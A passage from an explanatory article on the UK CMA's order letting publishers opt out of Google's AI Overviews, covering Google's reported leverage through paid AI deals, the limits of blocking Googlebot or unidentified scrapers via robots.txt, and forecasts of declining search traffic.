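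Forrest fears that if few publishers use the switch, Google will present this as proof that they are happy. The CMA seems aware that publishers may have other reasons for not using it. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee in July that the CMA would monitor what publishers earn and could bring forward work on payment for content if the order wasn't enough.

### Deals that depend on staying in

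Google may also have made opting out more expensive. Tobitt wrote in July that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. Publishers in the pilots would then lose the payments as well as the clicks. The Guardian and the Financial Times could face this choice, since Google was paying both to display their journalism in AI products.

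It isn't clear whether the order allows this. The order forbids Google to penalise publishers for opting out, but its examples concern how they are treated in ordinary search results. Google could reasonably refuse to pay publishers for Overviews if it isn't allowed to use their articles there. Its position would be weaker if the payments were for a different product, because it would then be using payments for one AI product to keep publishers in another.

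The CMA doesn't appear to have ruled on the question. It plans to treat new deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign that publishers' bargaining position has improved, so it would need to check what each deal requires a publisher to give up.

### A known bot and an unknown one

Identifying a bot lets a newspaper block it, but this is useful only if the newspaper can accept the consequences. It can block Googlebot with two lines in robots.txt, but it would then lose much of its search audience. The visitor at 09:14:12 in the invented log is a scraper that sends the newspaper no readers. The newspaper would lose nothing by blocking it, but can't do so while it mistakes the scraper for a subscriber.

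Hinds's bill would do little about Google, which could declare both uses of its bot and continue as before. Newspapers needed a rule that stopped Google from making one use a condition of the other.

The CMA could impose such a rule because Google is a known company with a dominant position and a large business in Britain. The 2024 Act applies only to very large companies, so the CMA couldn't use it against a small scraping firm even if somebody identified the firm. The order also doesn't stop other AI companies from buying scraped articles.

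Refusing Google may also become less damaging to publishers. A trade body's study of eight leading British publishers forecast that their search traffic from Google would halve by the third quarter of 2027 (Reeves, 2026, *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*). One publishing executive told Digiday that almost every big publisher had worked out what would happen if it left Google's index. If the forecast is right, more of them will find it practical to block Googlebot, because they will have fewer search visitors to lose.
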